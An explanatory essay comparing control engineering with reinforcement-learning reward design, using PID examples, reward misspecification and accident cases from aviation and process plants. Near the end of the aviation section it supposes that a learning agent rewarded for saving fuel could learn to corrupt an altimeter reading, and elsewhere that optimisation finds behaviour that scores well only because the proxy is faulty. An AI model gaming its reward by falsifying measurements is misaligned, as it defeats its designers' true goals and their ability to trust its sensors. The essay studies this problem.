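# What reward design can learn from control engineering, and where the comparison fails

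## What do a control engineer and a reward designer each specify?

Control engineering makes machines and processes behave as desired by measuring what they do and correcting it. Its applications include thermostats, autopilots, chemical plants and cruise control. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) traces both fields to dynamic programming, a method for choosing a sequence of actions by working backwards from their long-run consequences.

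For more than a century, control engineers have had to specify what their machines should achieve, and some machines failed because the specification was wrong. Designers of reward functions, the formulas that score an agent's behaviour, now have a similar job. How much they can learn from control engineers depends partly on what each group specifies.

### The feedback loop

A household furnace with a thermostat contains all the parts of a control system, and it is the first example in the textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*. A sensor measures the air temperature. The occupant chooses a desired temperature, the setpoint. The controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint to get the error. When the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve and the furnace (the actuator) adds heat faster than the house loses it. The temperature climbs slightly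 past the setpoint, the furnace turns off, the room cools to slightly below the setpoint, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the result of each action returns to the controller as a new measurement. The controller does not have to measure wind or detect open doors, since their effect appears in the error. In this example, temperature is the controlled variable, the measured quantity that the controller holds at its setpoint.

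Switching a furnace fully on and off is crude. Most industrial controllers use a graded formula with three terms, proportional, integral and derivative, which gives the PID controller its name. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, quote a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used it. The formula is

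u(t) = kp · e(t) + ki · ∫ e(τ) dτ + kd · de(t)/dt

where u is the command to the actuator, e is the error, and kp, ki and kd are gains, fixed numbers that the engineer chooses.

Some invented figures show what each term does. Suppose the setpoint is 20 °C, the outside air is 0 °C, and the room loses 0.2 kW for each degree it is warmer than outside. Holding the room at 20 °C then takes 4 kW.

The proportional term responds to the present error. With a gain of 1 kW per degree and no other term, the room warms to 16.7 °C and stays there, because an error of 3.3 degrees produces 3.3 kW of heating, which is what the room loses at that temperature. It cannot reach 20 °C, because the error and the heating would both be zero there. A higher gain reduces the remaining error but makes the loop more likely to oscillate. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave steady errors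 of 50%, 33% and 17%, and the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

The integral term adds up past errors. As long as the room stays at 16.7 °C, the sum keeps growing and the heating increases with it, so the command can settle only when the error is zero. Åström and Murray prove that, for any process, a loop with integral action has zero error if it reaches a steady state. The proof requires no model of the room or the furnace. The guarantee covers the error that the controller computes from its sensor, which may differ from the error in the temperature the occupant feels.

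The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. It forecasts the error a short time ahead by extending the present trend in a straight line, and it eases the furnace off as the room approaches 20 °C. It also amplifies sensor noise, and engineers often leave it out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 Chinese boiler and turbine units in which 94.4% of the controllers had only the proportional and integral terms.

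The control engineer specifies much more than the 20 °C setpoint. The engineer also fixes the controller's structure, meaning which signals it reads, which actuators it moves and which formula links them. The textbook chapter adds requirements for the loop as a whole. The loop must be stable at all times, follow its setpoint closely and resist disturbances, and it must do all this even when the engineer's model of the process is somewhat wrong.

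### Three ways to state a goal for the room

A setpoint, such as 20 °C, is the shortest statement of a goal. It doesn't specify how much fuel to use, or whether being two degrees too cold for an hour is worse than being one degree too cold for three. The engineer settles these questions implicitly by choosing the controller's gains.

A cost function makes them explicit. In optimal control, the branch of control engineering that derives controllers by minimising a cost, the usual formula penalises squared deviation from the target and squared control effort, as the lecture notes *Optimal Control* set out. For the room, with temperature T and heating power h, the cost of each hour could be

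(T − 20)² + 5h²

where 5 is a weight that the engineer has to choose. Squaring makes a four-degree error sixteen times as costly as a one-degree error. The engineer then looks for the behaviour with the lowest total. In the freezing weather assumed above, holding the room at 20 °C costs 80 per hour, all of it for heating. Holding it at 16.7 °C costs about 67, and no other steady temperature costs less. This is the temperature at which the proportional controller got stuck. Measured against the setpoint, it is a failure by 3.3 degrees, and under the cost function it is the best possible result, although the number 20 stands in both specifications.

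A reward is a cost with the sign reversed. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a small dictionary between the fields in which the agent is the controller, the environment is the system, and the reward of a stage is the opposite of its cost. For a pure setpoint task, *Integrating process design and control using reinforcement learning* (2021) suggests the negative of the squared error as the reward. The agent's objective is the expected sum

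r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further in the future. With γ = 0.99 per hour, a reward a day ahead counts for about 79% of the same reward now. The designer chooses γ too, so it belongs to the specification.

A sign change turns a cost into a reward, but rewards can take more forms than the costs of textbook optimal control. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) points out that practical optimal control algorithms usually restrict the form of the cost or of the system. A reward can be a generic function of state and action. For example, a reward designer could give the heating agent one point for every day nobody touches the dial. An agent can train on that reward even though no standard formula derives a controller from it.

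Some goals are hard to put into a formula. In preference learning, people compare examples of behaviour and say which they prefer, and training adjusts the agent to fit their judgements. Many such methods first train a reward model to predict these judgements and then use it as the reward function, though Knox notes in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that this step is optional. Written instructions can also serve as an objective. An occupant might tell an agent built on a language model to keep the house comfortable and the bill low. This instruction contains no number and no exchange rate between comfort and money, so the agent's earlier training has to supply both.

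### From a reward to a behaviour

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state the agent may be in. Vernade and colleagues use "policy" and "feedback controller" for the same thing. A thermostat's on-off rule is a policy written by an engineer. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward and an algorithm searches for the policy.

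In rough outline, the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. From many such steps, the algorithm estimates how much discounted reward will follow each action in each state if the agent keeps to its present policy afterwards. It then shifts the policy towards the actions with higher estimates and repeats both steps. If the estimates are exact and the problem is small enough, this process reaches the best policy. Practical algorithms use approximations. In the actor-critic family, which Vernade and colleagues take as their standard example, one learned function, the critic, supplies the estimates, and another, the actor, is the policy.

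The estimates cover future steps as well as the present one, so an agent can learn behaviour that nobody described to it. Suppose the heating agent is penalised for cold only from 6 a.m. Heating at 5 a.m. lowers the reward immediately, because it burns fuel, but raises it an hour later. An agent that can read the clock may learn to warm the house in advance.

A PID controller with a constant setpoint cannot do this at any setting of its gains, because it reads only the temperature. The policy class of a controller or agent is the set of all behaviours it could express, whatever its parameters. A PID controller has only three numbers for the engineer to vary. A neural network may have thousands or millions, and its policy class is far larger, though still limited. "Optimal" always means optimal within some policy class. *Stabilization Learning* (2026), for example, defines the best achievable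 cost as the lowest over all admissible policies. A larger class does not always produce a different answer. When the system is linear and the cost quadratic, the best policy of any kind is a fixed multiple of the state, so a wide search would find the same policy as a simple formula.

Vernade and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as almost synonymous with seeking optimality, while control engineers have historically put stability ahead of optimality because they had seen many designs that were optimal on paper but too fragile to use. Reinforcement learning developed largely in simulators, where an agent can try millions of actions, often without safety constraints, but controllers had to work on physical plants from the start.

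### Where a specification can be wrong

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early statement of the problem that the two fields share. He considered machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in before the action is complete. With such a machine, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Another was a machine trained to win a war game on points, which would pursue that win even at the cost of national survival if the rules left survival out.

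The true objective is what the designers want, but they give the machine a proxy objective. Under Knox's test of whether the two match, a perfectly aligned reward function ranks outcomes, and gambles between them, as the people concerned would. A proxy can fail this test, or fail in use, for four reasons.

The designer may have chosen the wrong quantity. Wiener's factory counts bottles, although its owner cares about profit. Knox gives the example of a grid on which an agent should walk to a goal square. A reward of −1 per step until arrival makes the total equal to minus the travel time, as intended. With an equally sensible-looking reward of +1 for each step towards the goal, and no discounting, an agent can collect more by stepping back and forth than by arriving.

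A designer can choose the right quantity and still measure it wrongly. Control Guru's *Components of a Control Loop* lists the temperature of the house and the signal from its sensor as separate items, and the loop acts only on the signal. If the thermostat hangs near a fire, the study stays cold while the error is zero. The textbook chapter gives a real example of a homeowner who put new ovens against the wall behind his thermostat and now freezes in his study when dinner is baking on a cold day. A reward computed from sensors has the same weakness.

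The target value itself can be wrong. A setpoint of 12 °C leaves the occupants cold even if the controller measures the temperature accurately and holds it there. Most rewards have no single target, but the relative sizes of their numbers play a similar role. Knox supposes that a successful drive scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which puts the three outcomes in the right order. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 4, so it ranks above leaving the car parked, whereas people would rank it below. Parking would rank higher only if a crash scored below −90.

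The last things to specify are the limits on action. A controller's authority is how far and how fast it may move an actuator, and too little or too much can do damage. In the freezing weather of the earlier example, a 3 kW furnace cannot bring the room above 15 °C, whatever the setpoint. A 10 kW furnace has ample power, but if its sensor sticks at a low reading, integral action will drive the furnace to full output and heat the room towards 50 °C. Engineers guard against this with an interlock, a separate device that cuts off the heat at some limit regardless of what the controller commands. The equivalent decision for a learning agent is which actions to make available to it, and this can matter as much as the reward.

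### Two claims about the comparison

The four faults can occur in both a thermostat and a learning agent, which is a reason to expect that lessons from control engineering apply to reward design. Whether they do depends on what happens after the specification has gone wrong, and two claims about that need testing.

One claim is that classical controllers stayed safe under a wrong objective because their structure limited what they could do. For example, a PID loop on a 5 kW furnace will not heat the room above 25 °C in freezing weather, whatever the setpoint. If this is right, a reward designer should copy these restrictions as well as the care engineers take in choosing targets. Evidence against the claim would include cases where a simple controller with a wrong target did great harm, or where something else, such as an interlock or an alert operator, prevented the harm.

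The other claim is that the analogy fails because learning systems apply more optimisation pressure, which is how widely and how hard a procedure searches the policy class for a high score. A thermostat's rule doesn't search when it runs, whereas a learning algorithm may try millions of variations and keep whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the proxy is faulty. This claim would be less plausible if a learning agent behaved much like a classical controller with the same objective, or if a stronger search did no worse by the true objective than a weak one.

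## How did aircraft automation fail by following the wrong target?

Feedback loops control an airliner on autopilot, and the pilots choose most of the setpoints. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold, for example, a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. A separate controller, the autothrottle, adjusts engine thrust, usually to hold a speed. Each has modes that determine which quantity it controls. Pilots select some modes directly. Others engage when a measurement crosses a threshold or when the pilots take another action, such as pulling back the thrust levers.

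The five crashes described here happened between 1992 and 2019 and killed 445 people. As far as investigators could tell, the automatic controllers worked as designed. The fault lay in the target, the measurement, the mode or the amount of authority the controller had.

### Air Inter 148: a number in the wrong unit

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approached Strasbourg in cloud with 96 people on board. The published approach had a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The captain started the descent at the correct distance, but the autopilot took the aircraft down at 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft hit a wooded mountain about a minute later, and 87 people died.

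On the A320, one knob and one small window served for both ways of setting a descent. In flight path angle mode, the pilot dialled an angle, and 3.3 degrees appeared as 3.3. In vertical speed mode, the same knob set hundreds of feet a minute, and 3,300 feet a minute appeared as 33. The two quantities are related by

vertical speed = ground speed × tan(angle)

At 145 knots, a plausible approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so a 3.3-degree descent requires a vertical speed of about 850 feet a minute. The investigators used about 800. The autopilot descended at roughly four times that rate, and at impact the descent angle was about 11 degrees.

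The investigators could not prove how the wrong value got there. Fire had destroyed the main flight data recorder's tape, and no device recorded what the window showed. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) rated two explanations "quite probable". In one, the captain thought the autopilot was in angle mode, because he had forgotten to change modes or had pressed an identical button nearby. In the other, he knew it was in vertical speed mode but dialled the 33 he remembered from his briefing. The investigators thought an equipment fault was improbable but could not exclude it, since eight months later a control panel on another Air Inter flight passed corrupted values to an autopilot.

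Under either probable explanation, the controlled variable, vertical speed, was at its setpoint of 3,300 feet a minute. The bars on the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer towards the selected target, were centred, which pilots take to mean that all is well. The vertical speed reading turned amber for about 40 seconds, but the pilots, who had 162 and 61 hours on this type of aircraft, were busy lining up with the runway. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed that the aircraft was too fast and extended the airbrakes without asking why.

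A ground-proximity alarm might have prevented the crash. In two earlier, similar incidents, such an alarm had alerted the crew to the wrong mode. Air Inter had decided against the device after trials in 1976 and 1977 produced too many false alarms. The investigators calculated that it would have sounded 18 seconds before impact. Pilots took five or six seconds on average to react, and the autopilot needed seven more to stop the descent, so in theory there was enough time. The investigators were still reluctant to conclude that the alarm would have saved the aircraft, because crews at one large airline had continued the approach after 60% of some 300 alarms.

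French authorities warned operators about confusing the two modes within a month of the crash. Air Inter fitted the alarm to its whole fleet in 1992 and stopped pairing two pilots who were new to the A320. The investigators also recommended that Airbus show the selected target on the main flight display and write it in ordinary units. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speeds with four digits. The nearest counterpart in reward design is a coefficient in the wrong unit, such as a penalty applied per second when the designer meant per hour.

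### Turkish Airlines 1951: an altitude of −8 feet

A Boeing 737 autothrottle normally holds the speed the pilots select. Just before touchdown, when the aircraft is below 27 feet with its flaps extended, the autothrottle stops holding that speed and brings the engines to idle. It gets the aircraft's height from a radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground by bouncing a radio signal off the surface. The aircraft has two radio altimeters, and the autothrottle uses the left one unless that system detects its own failure.

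On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with a selected speed of 144 knots when its left altimeter showed −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that the system classed the reading as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch to the right-hand altimeter. When the aircraft began to follow the glide path, the ideal line down to the runway, the autothrottle cut the engines to idle as if the aircraft were about to land.

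The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which read correctly, and it kept the aircraft on the glide path. Lift depends on the square of speed, so at the same angle to the air, a wing produces only 77% as much lift at 126 knots as at 144 knots. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to keep raising the nose to maintain lift, so the flight path still looked normal.

The pilots knew that one altimeter was wrong. The autothrottle depended on it, but this was not in any of their manuals, and the Dutch Safety Board concluded that they could not have known. Idle thrust also looked reasonable at first, because air traffic control had placed the aircraft above the glide path and it needed to lose height and speed. The word RETARD, which marks the landing mode, appeared on the displays, and later the frame of the speed indicator flashed, but nobody reacted until the stall warning sounded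 at 460 feet. The first officer then pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the levers back. By the time the crew selected full thrust, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

Boeing knew about this failure before the accident. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two incidents in which negative altimeter readings had put the autothrottle into landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to intervene. Boeing received little evidence of the problem. Two Turkish Airlines crews had similar problems shortly before the accident but did not report them, because the fault did not recur on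 the ground or on the flight home.

A week after the crash, Boeing notified all operators of the 737 about it. The Dutch Safety Board asked for a more reliable altimeter, a better autothrottle response to wrong readings, an assessment of an audible low-speed warning and regular practice in recovering from a stall. It criticised Boeing for not telling pilots in 2004, though perhaps too gently. Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951* cites a 2020 New York Times investigation which claimed that the Dutch inquiry had excluded or played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials. A reward designer faces the same fault when a broken sensor's false reading passes every validity check and the reward function uses it.

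### Asiana 214: no mode holding the speed

On 6 July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 were having difficulty managing their descent into San Francisco. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, describes the sequence in *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)*. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. That mode flies towards the altitude selected on the control panel, which was above the aircraft, so the autopilot started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. Neither he nor the pilot monitoring him nor the observer behind them noticed the mode change.

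The selected speed of 137 knots was still displayed and the airspeed measurement was accurate, but no control loop was using the measurement to hold the selected speed. As the pilot held the nose up to extend the descent, the speed fell to about 103 knots, and the aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

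Asiana acknowledged that the likely cause was the crew's failure to monitor and maintain airspeed. But according to KQED, it argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so even after a pilot put it in HOLD. American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB named the crew's handling of the descent, their monitoring of speed, and the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control as the main causes. It listed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents described inadequately, as a contributing factor. Asiana and the NTSB disagreed about blame, but in both accounts the pilots relied on a protection that was off.

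The NTSB asked Asiana to reinforce its procedures for changing autopilot settings and calling out the changes. Its investigators also thought the pilots needed more practice flying by hand. The airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and crews usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet, according to the NTSB staff presentation *Operational Factors*. The closest match in reward design is a requirement that everyone assumes the reward covers, although no term in it does. For example, a delivery robot's reward might count parcels but omit what the robot knocks over.

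### The 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated authority

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some conditions they made the nose rise too easily as the wing neared a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. When the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two vanes for measuring this angle, but MCAS read only one of them on any one flight.

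Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Boeing had assumed 0.6 degrees in its early hazard assessment, but test flights led the company to extend MCAS to lower speeds and give it more travel. A pilot could interrupt the movement with a switch on the control column, but if the vane still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again. The limit applied to each activation separately, so a stuck or miscalibrated vane could cause MCAS to move the stabiliser far more than 2.5 degrees in total.

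This happened to Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the left vane read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly trimmed it back up. After he handed control to the first officer, the corrections became too short to counter MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. From take-off the crew also had a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, and the alert for disagreement between the vanes did not work. The night before, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim motor and landed safely.

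The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew about MCAS when it acted on a false reading on 10 March 2019. They switched off the trim motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. According to the flight data, electric trim came back on, MCAS acted once more and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. By the time the US Federal Aviation Administration cleared it to fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed each part of the rule. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. A reward function would have the same flaw as the original MCAS if one unreliable classifier could trigger a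 safety penalty that accumulated at every step, until a false alarm outweighed the rest of the reward.

### Research on mode confusion

Human-factors researchers had described this kind of accident before most of these crashes happened. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes a machine is in a different mode from the one it is actually in. In their 1997 chapter *Automation Surprises*, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings used the title term for situations where automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. They traced these surprises to gaps in operators' understanding, combined with machines that can act without new instructions and give little feedback about what they are doing.

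In a 1994 experiment by Sarter and Woods, twenty airline pilots flew a scripted flight in a 737 simulator, designed to test their knowledge of the automation. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of modes or not knowing how the system would behave in unusual situations. Sarter and Woods later argued that more automation changes the typical mode error. The operator of a simple machine does the wrong thing because the machine is in an unexpected mode, but when a machine changes modes by itself, the operator more often fails to notice the change and so does nothing. Air Inter 148 probably fits the first pattern, since a pilot gave the command, while the main error at Amsterdam and San Francisco was failing to notice.

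*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study for the Dutch Safety Board, treated Turkish 1951 as an automation surprise and examined how training can leave pilots with "buggy mental models". Christopher Hart of the NTSB similarly said, in remarks about Asiana 214 quoted in WGBH's *NTSB* (2014), that designers trying to compensate for unreliable people had unwittingly made new errors possible, some more serious than the old ones.

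Asaf Degani, a human-factors researcher at NASA, and the computer scientist Michael Heymann turned the idea into a check that designers can run. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), they listed the machine's states and the events that move it from one state to another, and did the same for the operator's model of the machine. They then ran both descriptions together through every possible sequence of events. If any sequence puts the machine in one mode and the operator's model in another, and the difference matters to the task, the design contains an error state.

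The 777's autothrottle is a small example. A pilot might have a mental model with two states, "autothrottle on, speed protected" and "autothrottle off, speed unprotected". The machine has a third state, HOLD, in which the autothrottle is on but the speed is unprotected. Pulling the levers to idle in flight level change puts the machine into HOLD without changing the pilot's model. A check of this kind would find the mismatch before anyone flew the aircraft, but it needs an accurate account of what operators know and look at, which is hard to get. HOLD was on the display in front of the Asiana pilots, so a check that assumed they would read it might have missed the problem.

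### Design lessons and their limits

Showing the active target and its unit is the simplest remedy, but the French investigators found that putting information somewhere in the cockpit was not enough. On the A320's panel, the digits were three times as large as the letters naming the mode. The main display put a box around a new mode for ten seconds, but pilots could read the mode only when looking almost straight at it. The investigators judged displays by how well they would attract the attention of a pilot who already misunderstood the situation. By that standard, an audible low-speed warning, which the Dutch Safety Board wanted assessed, is better than displaying the word RETARD.

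Comparing sensors would have helped at Amsterdam and in both 737 MAX crashes, because each aircraft had a second instrument on board. With only two sensors, though, a controller can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is wrong, so it usually has to stop acting, as the revised MCAS does. That is reasonable for a function the aircraft rarely needs, but less so for a basic flight control, where designers often install a third sensor so that the system can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two. Boeing made a related objection when the Dutch investigators suggested telling crews to stop using the autothrottle if an altimeter failed in flight, saying this would needlessly give up the benefit of a backup. But the backup is useful only if the system recognises that the first instrument has failed, and at Amsterdam the system did not.

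A limit on authority has to cover the total effect. MCAS had a limit on each movement, but the crews could not overcome the sum of the movements. The revised limit is also tied to something outside the software, how much the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. A limit would have been harder to set in the Air Inter case. An A320 needs to descend at 3,300 feet a minute at other stages of a flight, so a fixed ceiling low enough to prevent the accident would have made the autopilot much less useful. A limit that varied with height above the ground could have worked, but it would have relied on a radio altimeter and so had the weakness that appeared at Amsterdam.

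Handovers between people and automation need to be visible in both directions. The Asiana pilots did not notice that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed. On the Turkish Airlines flight, the first officer pushed the levers forward, but the autothrottle closed them again. A safer design alerts pilots when it stops controlling a quantity and yields when a pilot clearly overrides it.

Each of these remedies would have either helped someone notice a wrong target or limited what the automation did with it. They matter because people usually catch a wrong target in time. French investigators estimated from reported incidents that mode errors like the one on the Air Inter flight went unnoticed for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours, and nearly all of those flights landed safely. Accident reports describe the rare occasions when the checks failed, so they cannot show how often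 a wrong target is harmless.

These controllers had no score to maximize, and their rules did not change during the flight. The A320's autopilot would have held a descent rate of 800 feet a minute as accurately as it held 3,300. Even with fixed rules, a wrong target was dangerous if the controller had enough authority over thrust or pitch to crash the aircraft. But fixed rules made the failures repeatable. The autothrottle reduced thrust whenever it received a negative altitude in the right configuration, and Boeing could study that response in a simulator years before the crash. The false reading also had to arise by accident, whereas a learning agent rewarded for saving fuel and able to influence the altimeter could discover that a false reading closes the throttles.

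## How did process plants fail while a controlled variable looked right?

Refineries, chemical works and power stations use feedback loops to hold levels, flows, temperatures and pressures at setpoints. Their owners rarely care about these quantities for their own sake. A refinery earns nothing by keeping the liquid in a tower at 6½ feet, but the level is easy to measure, and a tower at that level is usually working properly. Such a setpoint is a proxy objective, and a plant can be in serious trouble while the measurement operators watch looks acceptable.

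### Three Mile Island: a rising level and a falling amount of water

Water at 500 to 600 °F cooled the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Water that hot stays liquid only under high pressure, and a tank of water and steam called the pressuriser maintained that pressure. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), operators learned the rule that if the water level in the pressuriser was high enough, there was enough water.

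The rule works as long as liquid fills the rest of the cooling system, because a loss of water then lowers the level in the pressuriser. Operators also had a reason to avoid a high level. If water fills the pressuriser completely, which they called "going solid", no steam is left to act as a cushion, and a small change in volume can cause a large jump in pressure.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened and stuck. A light on the control panel went out when the power holding the valve open went off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but coolant was still escaping through it. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam pushed liquid into the pressuriser, so its water level rose while the reactor was losing water.

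*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that pressure dropped sharply two minutes into the accident. Two emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The pressurizer level kept rising, so the operators concluded that the system had plenty of water. They cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute, which left much of the core uncovered for long periods.

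The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that there would have been no core damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the injection. The automatic system had responded correctly, and the operators overrode it because they were controlling the wrong variable.

The level indicator was probably correct, according to the American Institute of Physics, although early reports said it was faulty. The operators should have changed their minds when the pressure fell while the coolant temperature stayed constant, which meant that the system was leaking. They did not realise their mistake for more than four hours.

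The mistake was predictable. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977 had several of the same features as the accident. One of the company's senior engineers then warned, 13 months before Three Mile Island, that operators needed more precise instructions, but nobody acted on the warning. In April 1978 an engineer at another utility asked how operators might respond to a rising level with falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never told its customers about the question.

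### Texas City: the right quantity, wrongly measured

At BP's Texas City refinery, the liquid level in a tower was the quantity that mattered. On 23 March 2005, workers were starting up the tower, which separates light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The normal level was 6½ feet, but Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that it reached 158 feet without the operators knowing. The level transmitter's calibration was based on data sheets that had probably not changed since 1975.

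The transmitter sensed the buoyancy of a weight hanging in the liquid near the bottom of the tower. Once liquid covered the weight, a further rise in level did not change the reading. But the reading fell as the liquid warmed, because warm liquid is less dense and supports the weight less. The display therefore showed a slowly falling level as the tower overfilled and heated up.

The liquid overflowed into a drum meant to catch releases. The drum filled, and liquid shot out of its stack and exploded (CSB, 2025). The explosions and fires killed 15 workers and injured 180.

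The operators had other evidence that the level was rising, because feed was entering the tower and the drain valve was closed. But the display showed a plausible number, and the control board operator kept the valve closed partly because of it. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) also found that the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were known to be faulty before the start-up, which should not have gone ahead. The tower had a history of start-ups with high levels.

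BP's own investigation emphasised that employees had failed to follow established procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). Federal investigators finally attributed the accident to failures across the whole corporation, in CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. Both accounts can be true, but BP's leaves more unexplained. The written procedures did not match how crews actually started the unit, managers had not corrected the difference, and the refinery had investigated only three of eight earlier releases from the same drum system.

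The two accidents need different remedies. A perfect level gauge would have prevented the overfilling at Texas City but changed nothing at Three Mile Island, where the gauge was probably already accurate. The operators there needed a different variable to rely on, or a rule for what to do when the level and pressure readings conflicted.

### Integral windup

A controller can also fail when its target is right and its sensor is accurate, through what engineers call integral windup. The integral term of a PID controller adds up past errors, on the assumption that a bigger command will reduce the error. This stops being true when an actuator reaches its limit, or saturates, which Calerga's *PID Windup* describes as breaking the feedback loop. The error persists, the sum keeps growing, and the controller later acts on a large command unrelated to present conditions.

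The heated room from the first section can show how this happens. The room loses 0.2 kW for each degree it is warmer than the freezing air outside, and each kilowatt of heating beyond that loss warms it by one degree an hour. The controller updates hourly. Its proportional gain is 0.4 kW per degree, and its integral term grows each hour by 0.08 kW per degree of error.

A partly blocked fuel line limits the furnace to 3 kW, which is just enough to hold the room at 15 °C. The room has settled at its setpoint of 15 °C, with the integral term at 3 kW. The occupant raises the setpoint to 20 °C. The error is now 5 degrees, so the controller commands 5 kW, with 2 kW from its proportional term and 3 kW from its integral term. The furnace still delivers only 3 kW, so the temperature does not move and the integral term grows by 0.4 kW each hour. After ten hours the integral term has reached 7 kW, and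 the controller is commanding 9 kW.

Then someone clears the fuel line, and the furnace can deliver up to 10 kW. It immediately runs at 9 kW. An hour later the room is too warm at 21 °C, but the integral term has grown to 7.4 kW. The proportional term subtracts only 0.4 kW, so the furnace keeps running at 7 kW, although 4 kW would hold the room at 20 °C. The integral term can shrink only while the room is too warm, so the room must stay too warm until the term has come down.

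| Hours after the fuel returns | Temperature with windup (°C) | Integral term with windup (kW) | Temperature without windup (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 7.4 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 23.8 | 7.3 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 22.9 | 5.3 | 19.9 |
| 12 | 21.3 | 4.5 | 20.0 |

The damage depends on how long the actuator was at its limit. If the blockage had lasted a week, the furnace would have run at full output for about a day afterwards and brought the room close to 50 °C.

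The last column shows the result of conditional integration, a standard remedy that stops the sum from growing while the actuator is at its limit. The integral term stays at 3 kW during the blockage, and afterwards the room approaches 20 °C without overshooting. Another remedy is back-calculation. As IEEE describes it, the controller multiplies the difference between its command and what the actuator can deliver by a gain, and feeds the result back to the integrator. Here the difference is 2 kW, so a gain of 0.2 per hour removes 0.4 kW an hour, which cancels what the error adds. Both methods are inexpensive and common in industry, but they need information about what the actuator actually did. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked this information about the relief valve because their light showed only the power supply.

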